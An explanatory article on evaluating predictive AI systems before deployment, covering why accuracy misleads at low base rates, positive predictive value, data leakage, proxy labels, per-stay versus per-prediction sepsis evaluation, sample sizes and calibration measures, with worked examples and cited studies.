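# What to check before deploying an AI system, beyond overall accuracy

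## What does an accuracy figure leave out?

Pre-deployment evaluation covers the tests an organisation runs and the judgements it makes before an AI system's outputs affect real decisions. It matters most where mistakes are serious, such as in a hospital that wants early warning of patients whose condition is worsening, a bank that screens payments for fraud, or a public agency that chooses which benefit claims to inspect. Many evaluations lead with accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right. Accuracy is easy to compute and report, but a system that never flags a case can also score very well when the cases it should flag are rare.

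### From past cases to decisions

Most systems of this kind are predictive models. To train one, a developer collects past cases with known outcomes, such as patients who did or did not develop an infection, and runs a learning algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs fit those outcomes. A close fit to the training data is weak evidence that the model will work on new cases, because a flexible model can also fit measurement errors and local quirks that will not recur. In a 2024 explainer for Real World Data Science, a Royal Statistical Society site, Isabel Sassoon points out that the more perfectly a model matches noisy training data, the less well it will fit other data. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and measure performance on this test set.

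The model usually gives each case a score, often a probability. Somebody then has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the system or its user acts by raising an alert, blocking a payment or opening an inspection. Hospital tools such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients for their risk of sepsis, can raise alarms only once someone has set a threshold. The choice of threshold has large effects. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) applied several thresholds to one set of scores in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial built on artificial data. Without any change to the model, lowering the threshold from 0.568 to 0.280 raised the share of events caught from 78% to 95% and cut the share of alerts that were correct from 70% to 35%.

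### Ten thousand cases

Suppose an organisation tests two candidate systems on 10,000 cases, of which 300 are events, such as patients who deteriorate or fraudulent payments. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of events among all cases, here 3%. The first system never raises an alert. The second has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning it flags 60% of the events, and a specificity of 94%, meaning it leaves 94% of the non-events unflagged.

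| | Never alerts | 60% sensitivity, 94% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 0 | 180 |
| Missed events | 300 | 120 |
| False alerts | 0 | 582 |
| Non-events left alone | 9,700 | 9,118 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Positive predictive value | undefined | 23.6% |

The system that never raises an alert is four percentage points more accurate, but only the other system detects any events. That system's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true events, is about 24%, so roughly three in four of its alerts are false. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alert. A false alert does less harm when a nurse rechecks a chart than when a bank freezes a customer's account.

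The reason for the odd ranking becomes clear when one writes accuracy in terms of the other measures:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

With a base rate of 3%, accuracy is 0.03 times sensitivity plus 0.97 times specificity. Even if the second system caught all 300 events, its accuracy would rise only to 94.2%, still below that of the system that never alerts. A system is more accurate than one that never alerts only when its true alerts outnumber its false ones, meaning its PPV exceeds 50%. This is because accuracy gives a miss and a false alert the same weight, which few hospitals would do.

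Accuracy can also mislead when a model estimates probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures and classed accuracy as "improper" at most of the thresholds that clinicians would use, meaning that it can favour a model with wrong probabilities over one with the right ones. For example, if doctors want to act at a 10% risk, a model with correct probabilities will flag many patients whose risk is between 10% and 50%. Most of these patients will not have the disease, and each false alert lowers accuracy. A model that understated their risk would flag fewer people and score higher. Net benefit, which weights false alerts by their relative harm, is one of the measures designed to avoid this problem.

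A common fix is to use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It ranks the two systems more sensibly, giving the silent one 50% and the other 77%. But because balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate, it does not show how many alerts will be false.

### The same model where events are rarer

Sensitivity depends only on what happens among the events, and specificity only on what happens among the non-events. PPV draws on both groups, so it changes with their proportions:

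PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity))

The table below keeps sensitivity at 60% and specificity at 94%, and varies only the number of events in each 10,000 cases.

| Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 540 | 52.6% | 90.6% |
| 3% | 180 | 582 | 23.6% | 93.0% |
| 1% | 60 | 594 | 9.2% | 93.7% |
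| 0.1% | 6 | 599 | 1.0% | 94.0% |

As events become rarer, the number of true alerts falls and the number of false alerts barely changes, yet accuracy rises. At a base rate of 0.1%, staff would work through about 100 alerts for each real event, even though the system's accuracy is higher than at a base rate of 10%.

A better model's PPV also falls as events become rarer. Baygin and colleagues found that, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, PPV fell from 88.9% when half of the cases were events to 0.8% when one in a thousand was.

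A test set that contains a larger share of events than occurs in use can overstate the system's PPV. The ovarian tumour data that Van Calster and colleagues use as their running example have a base rate of 49%. That is reasonable for women who already have a tumour and are under specialist examination, but PPV measured on these data would be a poor guide to PPV among women in general. The model in the table would have a PPV of 91% on a test set in which half of the cases were events, but 24% at a base rate of 3%. These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of cases changes. In practice they may change too, for instance if the events in a new setting are milder and harder to detect.

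### Ranking, and what remains open

Some measures don't depend on a threshold. Discrimination is how well a model's scores rank events above non-events, and it is usually summarised by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The model in the ovarian tumour example had an AUROC of 0.91.

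The AUROC compares events with non-events in pairs, so the base rate does not affect it. Some researchers consider this a flaw that makes the measure misleading when events are rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that it measures ranking correctly. But they add that no AUROC value is high enough to establish that a model is useful. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every probability by 100 would not change it, even though a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then appear safe.

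These figures also leave out calibration, stability and generalisation. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the event occurs in about 20 of every 100 cases given a 20% risk. Stability is how little the output for one case would change if the developer retrained the model, or if a clerk entered the same facts differently. Generalisation is whether performance holds up on cases from other places, times or populations than the training data. A model that does well on one of these may not do well on the others. For example, a model that is well calibrated in the hospital that built it may be badly calibrated in the next town.

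### What published evaluations have omitted

Developers tend to inherit their evaluation habits from research. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined these habits in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, sampling 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences in language processing and computer vision, including medical imaging. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used data from a different distribution; some used both. Only 31 reported the statistical significance of differences, and 26 gave error bars or some other measure of variation. Separate results for subgroups were rare, and fairness analyses were absent.

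Researchers typically write papers to show that one learning method is better than another, and a headline score on familiar data is reasonable for that purpose. An organisation considering a deployment needs to predict what will happen when the model enters a particular workplace. Making that prediction from a headline score requires several assumptions, of which Hutchinson and colleagues identify six. Three of them are that all failures are equally bad, that the test data resemble the data in use, and that the input ceases to matter once the model has made its prediction. Under the last assumption, failing to recognise a pedestrian on the pavement counts the same as failing to recognise one who is crossing the road. They add that even sophisticated evaluations usually drop only one or two of the six assumptions.

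That sample is now several years old, but later reviews mostly find similar gaps. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In health care, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 247 studies from a search in January 2025. The studies assessed accuracy most often (57.9%), while 6.9% assessed robustness. The review classed 37.7% as assessing fairness and inclusiveness, but it also counted terms such as "concise" and "comprehensive" under that heading. Probably far fewer studies compared results between groups of patients, so the figure is weak evidence of improvement since 2022.

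The pattern extends beyond medicine. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) covers 421 studies that applied language processing to students' evaluations of teaching. Forty-two of them reported only accuracy, and two explicitly measured fairness or group performance.

Reviews of clinical prediction models show that studies often omit calibration and external validation. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, on sepsis after abdominal surgery, found that nine of 45 studies explicitly analysed calibration. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia*, on age-related muscle loss, found that 10 of 28 assessed it. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a setting that had no part in building it. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* found that one of 26 studies reported it.

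Reporting has improved in some respects. According to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), the share of papers in that field that report standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% since 2022. One possible reason is that a researcher can often obtain a standard deviation by rerunning the same experiment, whereas external validation requires another institution's data. Lack of awareness seems a less likely explanation for the gaps that persist. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) traced 22 recurring concerns about evaluation through 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024, and found that the checklists research institutions issue to authors still do not explicitly address many of them.

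### Who holds the missing information

An organisation that wants to deploy a model therefore has to gather much of the missing information itself, and one person rarely has all of it. The data scientist who builds or tests the model knows where the training data came from, how many versions failed before this one, and how uncertain the test results are, but usually knows less about what happens after an alert.

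The operations team includes the ward staff, fraud analysts or caseworkers whose work the system will join, and the people who maintain the data feeds. They know the base rate on an ordinary day, how colleagues really fill in the forms, and how many alerts staff can handle in a shift. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the broader point that the operator of a system often controls the most informative data about it. This access allows stronger evaluation but raises doubts about independence, so the paper recommends open definitions and methods, and external audits.

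The decision maker is the person or body that approves, limits or refuses the deployment. Decision makers know their institution's legal duties, what else the money could buy, and how much worse a miss would be than a false alert, but they tend to lack evidence. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes leaders who must justify deployments without knowing what happens in settings like their own. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, attribute this to metrics that reflect the priorities of model development and hide differences between users and workflows. They have an interest in this diagnosis because they are promoting their own measurement programme, but it fits what Hutchinson and colleagues found. Technical staff may also lack support. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of teams that build products on language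 models, notes that practitioners often evaluate them without dedicated infrastructure or methodological guidance.

In the 10,000-case example, the data scientist can supply the 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity, but only the operations team can confirm that the base rate is really 3% and that someone will have time to look at 762 alerts. The decision maker then has to judge whether 180 timely warnings justify 582 false ones, given that the system will miss another 120 events.

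## Can the test itself be trusted?

The 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity in the 10,000-case example came from a test set, and the calculations so far have assumed both are correct. Either figure could be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. Information about the test cases may have reached the model during training, or the recorded outcomes may differ from the ones the organisation cares about. The team may count cases in a way that does not match what staff experience, and a test set with few events gives figures with a wide margin of error. These problems come first because they would also make any later check on the same data unreliable.

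### Leakage

Leakage happens when a model has access to information in training or testing that it will not have in use. It usually makes the results look too good.

Duplicate records are the simplest cause of leakage. If the same record appears in the training data and the test set, a flexible model can memorise the outcome instead of predicting it. Having several records from one person causes a subtler version of the problem, because a model may learn to identify the person from one scan and reproduce the outcome when given another. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a study of tissue images that had the same patients in both sets, although its claim was about new patients. Developers can avoid this by assigning each person to only one set, but they don't always know which records belong to the same person. *bioLeak*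 (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, reports that near-identical samples appeared in separate public studies, probably because some came from the same patients. Holding out a whole study therefore did not guarantee an independent test.

Another cause is information from after the prediction time, when the system must give its output. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three models to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions in a public database. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge. All three models had an AUROC of about 0.97, higher than that of published models that also used the rest of the patient's record. Among the strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which would come too late to help a doctor.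 Of 92 published studies that used versions of this database to predict an outcome of the same admission, 37 used diagnosis codes as inputs, even though the database's documentation warns against it. Ramadan and colleagues did not examine other databases, so the rate elsewhere is unknown.

This kind of leakage can be hard to notice. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), ten models all reached an AUROC of about 0.89. Removing two inputs that reflected an existing diagnosis lowered each model's AUROC by about 0.05. Because the leakage raised every model's score almost equally, comparing the models would not have revealed it. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), an audit found that an earlier version of a model for predicting death in intensive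 care had used the total length of stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves.

Preprocessing can also cause leakage. Before training, developers typically rescale the inputs, fill in missing values and choose which inputs to keep. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, the test cases influence the model. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured the effect in 600 paired comparisons, each with and without one type of leak. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) ran similar experiments on 2,047 datasets. The table gives some of their average results.

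| Source of leakage | Average change in AUROC | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling inputs before the split | about 0 | Sharma |
| Filling gaps with medians before the split | −0.001 | Sharma |
| Copying 20% of the test cases into the training data | +0.015 | Sharma |
| Choosing inputs with the help of test outcomes | +0.019 | Sharma |
| Replacing categories with their average outcome before the split | +0.024 | Sharma |
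| Choosing among models by their test results | +0.040 | Roth |
| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | +0.045 | Roth |

Most of the harmful steps use the outcomes of the test cases. For example, a developer might replace each postcode with the average outcome of the cases there. If a postcode has only two cases and one is in the test set, that case's own outcome makes up about half of its input value. In a further experiment by Sharma, this kind of averaging raised the AUROC by 0.059 when each category had about two cases and by 0.006 when each had about fifty.

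Textbooks commonly warn against rescaling data before the split, but Roth found that this mistake matters least and that choosing among models on the test set matters much more. This is useful for deciding what an auditor should check first, but it doesn't make the other mistakes safe. Both studies used tables of data and mostly random splits, and Sharma notes that leakage in real projects can be far larger. One of the studies that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and its main finding no longer held after the correction.

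Kapoor and Narayanan could check the complete code and data for 12 studies on predicting civil war, including that one. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, and only those four had leakage. After correction, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the four studies and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC in the fourth.

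Kapoor and Narayanan also surveyed the wider literature and found 22 reviews, from 17 scientific fields, that documented errors in machine-learning research. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The count doesn't measure how often leakage occurs, because nobody drew a representative sample. In individual reviews, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in one of satellite imaging.

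### Auditing for leakage

Sharma suggests organising an audit around the question of what information from the test cases could have influenced the model, and how directly.

1. Write down the prediction time, and the dates that separate the training data from the test data.
2. Establish when each input becomes available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on the time at which the record system stored a value, because other timestamps can mislead. Even the flag that marks a condition as "present on admission" is one that coders add later.
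3. Delete everything recorded after the prediction time, rebuild the inputs, and check that they have not changed. *OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when lung cancers become resistant to a drug, includes an automated test of this kind. Its developers added the test after finding that two inputs used later samples. Without those samples, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to chance.
4. Search for people, duplicates and near-duplicates that appear in both sets.
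5. List every step that learned something from data, including the choice of inputs, model and threshold, and confirm that it used only training data. Ask how many versions the team compared on the test set.
6. Show the most influential inputs to someone who knows the work, and rerun the test without any that look suspicious.

A data scientist can do most of this, but it often takes a nurse or a caseworker to explain that staff fill in a particular field only after the decision. Kapoor and Narayanan provide a sheet of 21 questions that developers can use to argue that their model is free of leakage, though they point out that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. For a manager with less time, *Your ML model passed every test* (Pandey, 2026) proposes asking the team how it built the test set, where the time boundary lies, and what share of the test cases are near-duplicates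 of training cases; a team that cannot answer in a paragraph probably has not checked.

### Labels that stand for the wrong thing

A test marks each prediction right or wrong by comparing it with a label, which is the recorded outcome. Even when the test set is completely separate from the training data, the test measures only agreement with the labels, which may record something other than what the decision depends on.

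The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied it at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The extra care was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted health spending, which it did well for both groups.

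Spending did not accurately reflect need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, annual spending averaged $1,801 less for Black patients than for white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to receive the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

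They then trained new models on the same data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. They also worked with the algorithm's developer to try a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. Recorded conditions are an imperfect measure too, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

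No test against spending data would have exposed this problem, however large or carefully separated the test set. Somebody had to compare the scores with a different measure of need.

Other labels have similar weaknesses. Diagnosis codes can be unreliable as outcomes as well as inputs. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a tutorial on hospital data, warns that coders often record too few or too many conditions, partly because the codes are used for billing. A model trained on clinicians' past decisions may also learn to miss the same conditions they did. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* gives delirium, heart failure and depression as likely examples. Outside medicine, a fraud label may mean only that a customer complained, and a benefits agency knows the truth mainly about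 the claims it chose to inspect. Faulty answer keys cause the same problem in tests of AI agents.

When events are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort test results. If 1% of the 9,700 non-events in the earlier example are mislabelled as events, they add 97 false events to the 300 real ones, so nearly a quarter of the labelled events are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the scores, the system's sensitivity will appear to be about 47% instead of 60%. If the training labels contain the same systematic errors as the test labels, the model may learn to reproduce them and look better than it is.

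One check is to write down what the decision depends on next to what the label records, and discuss the difference with the people who do the work. Experts can then independently judge a sample of cases, including some that the system did not flag. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several experts and keeping their disagreements visible, because specialists often differ and a single expert's label hides the uncertainty.

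### What counts as one case

When a system scores each person only once, each person is one case. Many systems score the same person repeatedly, so the evaluator has to decide whether a case is a person, a hospital stay or a single prediction.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on this choice. The researchers studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals, near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 stays, or 3.3%. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Clinicians did not see the scores, and the researchers treated a score of 25 or more as an alert.

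Each stay first received a single score. This was the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

They then evaluated the same model's predictions for the same patients hour by hour. For every hour starting two hours after admission, they took the patient's highest score in the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. Averaged over the hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

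Tuttle and colleagues give several reasons why the per-stay method overstates the model's performance. It uses the time sepsis began to choose which score to count, but nobody at the bedside can know that time in advance. If a patient triggers alerts on Monday and Tuesday and develops sepsis on Friday, the calculation leaves out the early false alerts. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. Finally, the method calculates sensitivity from an eight-hour window and specificity from entire stays. Each can be interpreted separately, but the AUROC that combines them does not correspond to any decision a clinician faces.

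Part of the fall in PPV comes from a lower base rate. Far fewer than 3.3% of patients develop sepsis in any given eight hours, and PPV falls with the base rate even when a model ranks patients equally well. Staff would still have to deal with the 24 false alerts.

Many hospitals mute an alert for some time after it fires to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think this is probably because patients who develop sepsis often trigger false alerts earlier, which mute the alert when it is most needed. Muting could therefore remove most of the system's value, and a test of the model alone would not show this.

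Tuttle and colleagues say the per-stay method may still be useful for some purposes. Per-prediction results depend on the chosen windows and time horizon, and are harder to interpret clinically. They think neither method fully settles how to assess a model that updates its predictions, so they recommend that evaluators routinely use the per-prediction method alongside the per-stay one. They also caution that they tested the general version of the model in one health system, without adapting it to local data, and an evaluation in four other hospital systems found a smaller gap between the methods.

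The right unit of analysis depends on what the organisation wants to know. A per-stay analysis can show how many patients with sepsis received some warning, while a ward manager planning staff time needs the number of alerts per shift. A bank could similarly count payments, cards or customers. If an evaluator counts every prediction, people with long records can dominate the result. *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this by giving each patient the same total weight.

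### Too few events

Sensitivity is a share of the events, so its margin of error depends on the number of events and not on the size of the whole test set. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a measured sensitivity of 60% and 300 events, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with a true sensitivity between about 54% and 66%. With 30 events, the margin is 17.5 points and the range is about 42% to 78%. A hospital might accept a system at the top of that range and reject one at the bottom. The accuracy figure would not show this uncertainty, because it is based on all 10,000 cases and has a margin of only half a point.

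The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose a system handles 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the true rate could still be near 1%. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ n, known as the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials. These calculations assume that the trials are independent, so 300 predictions about ten patients are much weaker evidence than 300 predictions about 300 patients.

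The same arithmetic gives the number of cases a test needs. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) suggests a 95% interval no wider than 10 percentage points in total for measures such as sensitivity and PPV. For a sensitivity of 60%, this requires about 370 events, or 12,300 cases at a base rate of 3%, so the 10,000-case test is slightly too small. Estimating PPV this precisely requires only about 3,600 cases here, because alerts are more common than events.

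Evaluators have often relied on a rule of thumb instead. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, advised using at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept such rules as a starting point but object that they are the same for every model and setting. They recommend calculating the sample size needed to estimate each important measure precisely, including calibration, discrimination and net benefit, and using the largest.

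Their worked example is a model that predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of them do. Estimating its AUROC precisely requires 347 patients, but estimating its calibration precisely requires 949, including 408 who deteriorate. They also simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, using a model whose probabilities were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies, purely by chance.

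The rarer the outcome, the more patients a validation study needs. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, used the method of Riley and colleagues to calculate sample sizes for three outcomes, assuming an AUROC of 0.7. A validation study would need 416 patients for an outcome that affects half of them, 1,538 for one that affects 20%, and 18,839 for death, which affects 2%. That last figure is more than most hospitals could collect alone.

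A validation study may not always need to produce precise estimates. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) consider how much a larger study would improve the decision about whether to use a model. In their covid-19 example, this approach required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely did. A small study can be enough if the model is clearly useful or clearly useless, but the individual probabilities will still be uncertain.

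If the team cannot add to the existing data, it should at least report confidence intervals. One of the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan examined had only 11 events in its test set. Its model's AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives it was reported to outperform. An interval can also be unreliable because of how it is computed. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into parts and use each part in turn as the test set. Roth found that the usual way of computing a 95% interval from the results captured the true value only 55% of the time.

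### What PROBAST+AI asks

Reviewers can check for these problems using *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging studies of prediction models in health care. Most of it applies in other fields too. One part covers the model's development. The other, summarised below, contains 18 questions about its evaluation.

| Area | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Participants and data sources (3 questions) | Suitable data and study design; inclusion rules that give a representative dataset |
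| Predictors (4) | Same definitions and preprocessing for everyone; assessment without knowledge of the outcome; availability at the time of use |
| Outcome (4) | Appropriate definition, the same for everyone; assessment without knowledge of the predictors; a suitable interval between predictors and outcome |
| Analysis (7) | Testing beyond the training data; reasonable sample size; handling of missing data; no artificial balancing of the test set; no leakage between training and test sets; every development step repeated in any resampling; suitable measures, such as calibration, discrimination and net benefit |

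The reviewer answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information", and then rates the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear. The rating requires judgement, because a single "no" does not automatically mean a high risk. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, a systematic error in the results, from imprecision, which comes from a small sample. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not remove bias, so a test with data leakage would give a wrong result even with a million cases.

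Users of the tool also judge separately whether the participants, predictors and outcome match the intended use. This matters in cases like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, where an evaluation could measure spending accurately and have a low risk of bias, yet be a poor guide to a programme meant for the sickest patients.

None of the 18 questions directly covers what counts as one case, so anyone reviewing a system that raises repeated alerts should add a question about it. For a purchased system, many of the answers may at first be "no information". The organisation can then ask the vendor for the missing evidence before relying on the advertised performance.

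## Do the stated probabilities match what happens?

Once a team trusts its test set, it can check the model's probabilities. People often act on these numbers directly. A doctor may recommend treatment when the risk exceeds 10%, and a bank may price a loan by the predicted chance of default. Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, give the usual formal definition of a well-calibrated model:

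P(event | score = p) = p, for every p

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event happens. For example, the event should happen in 20% of the cases that the model scores at 20%. This definition applies to any stated probability, including the confidence that a language model attaches to its answer. Calibration describes groups of cases, so a single outcome cannot show that a probability of 20% was wrong.

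### A model that overstates risk

The table below returns to the example of 10,000 cases and 300 events, this time with a model that gives four different scores.

| Score | Cases | Expected events | Actual events | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 60 | 21 | 0.35% |
| 5% | 2,400 | 120 | 44 | 1.8% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 155 | 25.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 680 | 300 | 3.0% |

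Of the 1,000 cases scored at 20%, only 80 (8%) had the event, so the predicted risk was 2.5 times the actual rate. The model's AUROC is still 0.88 because cases with higher scores have the event more often.

In every row, the model overstates the odds of the event (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by a factor of about 2.9. Dividing all the odds by 2.9 would correct the scores without changing their order, so the AUROC would still be 0.88, and no other measure of ranking could detect the error either. The AUROC would also stay at 0.88 if every score's odds were halved, which turns 20% into 11%, or doubled, which turns 20% into 33%.

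Miscalibration changes a decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the stated risk and the true one. If the organisation acts on risks of 10% or more, this model flags 1,600 cases, while a corrected version would flag 600. The extra 1,000 have a true risk of 8%, which is below the threshold. If the threshold were 6%, both versions would flag the same 1,600 cases.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation study of two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data from 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overstated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment and NICE Framingham would select 206, so choosing the model with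 the higher AUROC would have led to overtreatment.

### Four levels of calibration

In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration. The loosest compares averages using the O:E ratio, the observed number of events divided by the expected number, which should be close to 1. In the table it is 300 ÷ 680, or 0.44. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model with an AUROC of 0.91, it was 1.23, so 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted.

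The next level uses a calibration intercept and slope. Analysts convert each score to its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, and fit a line:

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(score)

The intercept is the estimate of a when b is fixed at 1. Ideally it is 0. A negative value means the model overstates risk on average, and a positive value means it understates risk. The model in the table has an intercept of about −1.05, so its predicted odds are 2.9 times too high. The intercept for ADNEX was 0.81, so the odds of cancer were roughly 2.2 times those predicted.

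The slope b describes the spread of the scores and should be 1. If it is below 1, the scores are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. For example, with a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0, cases scored at 10% and 90% would have true risks of about 20% and 80%. A slope above 1 means the scores are too close to the average. The slope for ADNEX was 0.93 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread was about right.

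A good intercept and slope can still hide errors in part of the range. The third level therefore requires stated and observed risks to agree at every score, which evaluators check with a calibration plot. To draw one:

1. Sort the test cases by score and divide them into groups, usually five or ten of equal size.
2. For each group, plot the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of cases with the event on the vertical axis.
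3. Add the diagonal, where the two are equal, and a confidence interval for each point.
4. Add a smoothed curve, because the choice of groups affects how the plot looks.
5. Show the distribution of scores underneath, so that readers can see where the data are thin.

A model overstates risk where its points fall below the diagonal and understates it where they fall above. If the curve is above the diagonal at low scores and below it at high ones, the scores are too extreme. Every point for the model in the table would fall below the diagonal, while the ADNEX curve was almost entirely above it.

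The strictest level requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of inputs. Van Calster and colleagues regard this as unachievable in practice, but an evaluator can draw separate calibration plots for groups that matter. Suppose a model gives 1,000 cases a 20% risk, with 500 cases from each of two clinics, and the event occurs in 50 cases at one clinic and 150 at the other. The overall rate matches the predicted 20%, but the clinics' rates are 10% and 30%. Calibration within groups can also conflict with other definitions of fairness.

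### Brier score and expected calibration error

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where y is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.0305, while giving every case the base rate of 3% would score 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291. By this measure, the model is worse than using the base rate, despite its AUROC of 0.88, purely because of its calibration. Correcting the odds would lower its score to 0.0253.

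The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so a poor score doesn't show which one is the problem. It also depends on the base rate. Always predicting the base rate scores 0.25 when half of the cases are events and 0.0099 when 1% are, so a low score may only mean that events are rare. The scaled Brier score adjusts for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the score from always predicting the base rate. In the example, it is −0.05 before correction and 0.13 after.

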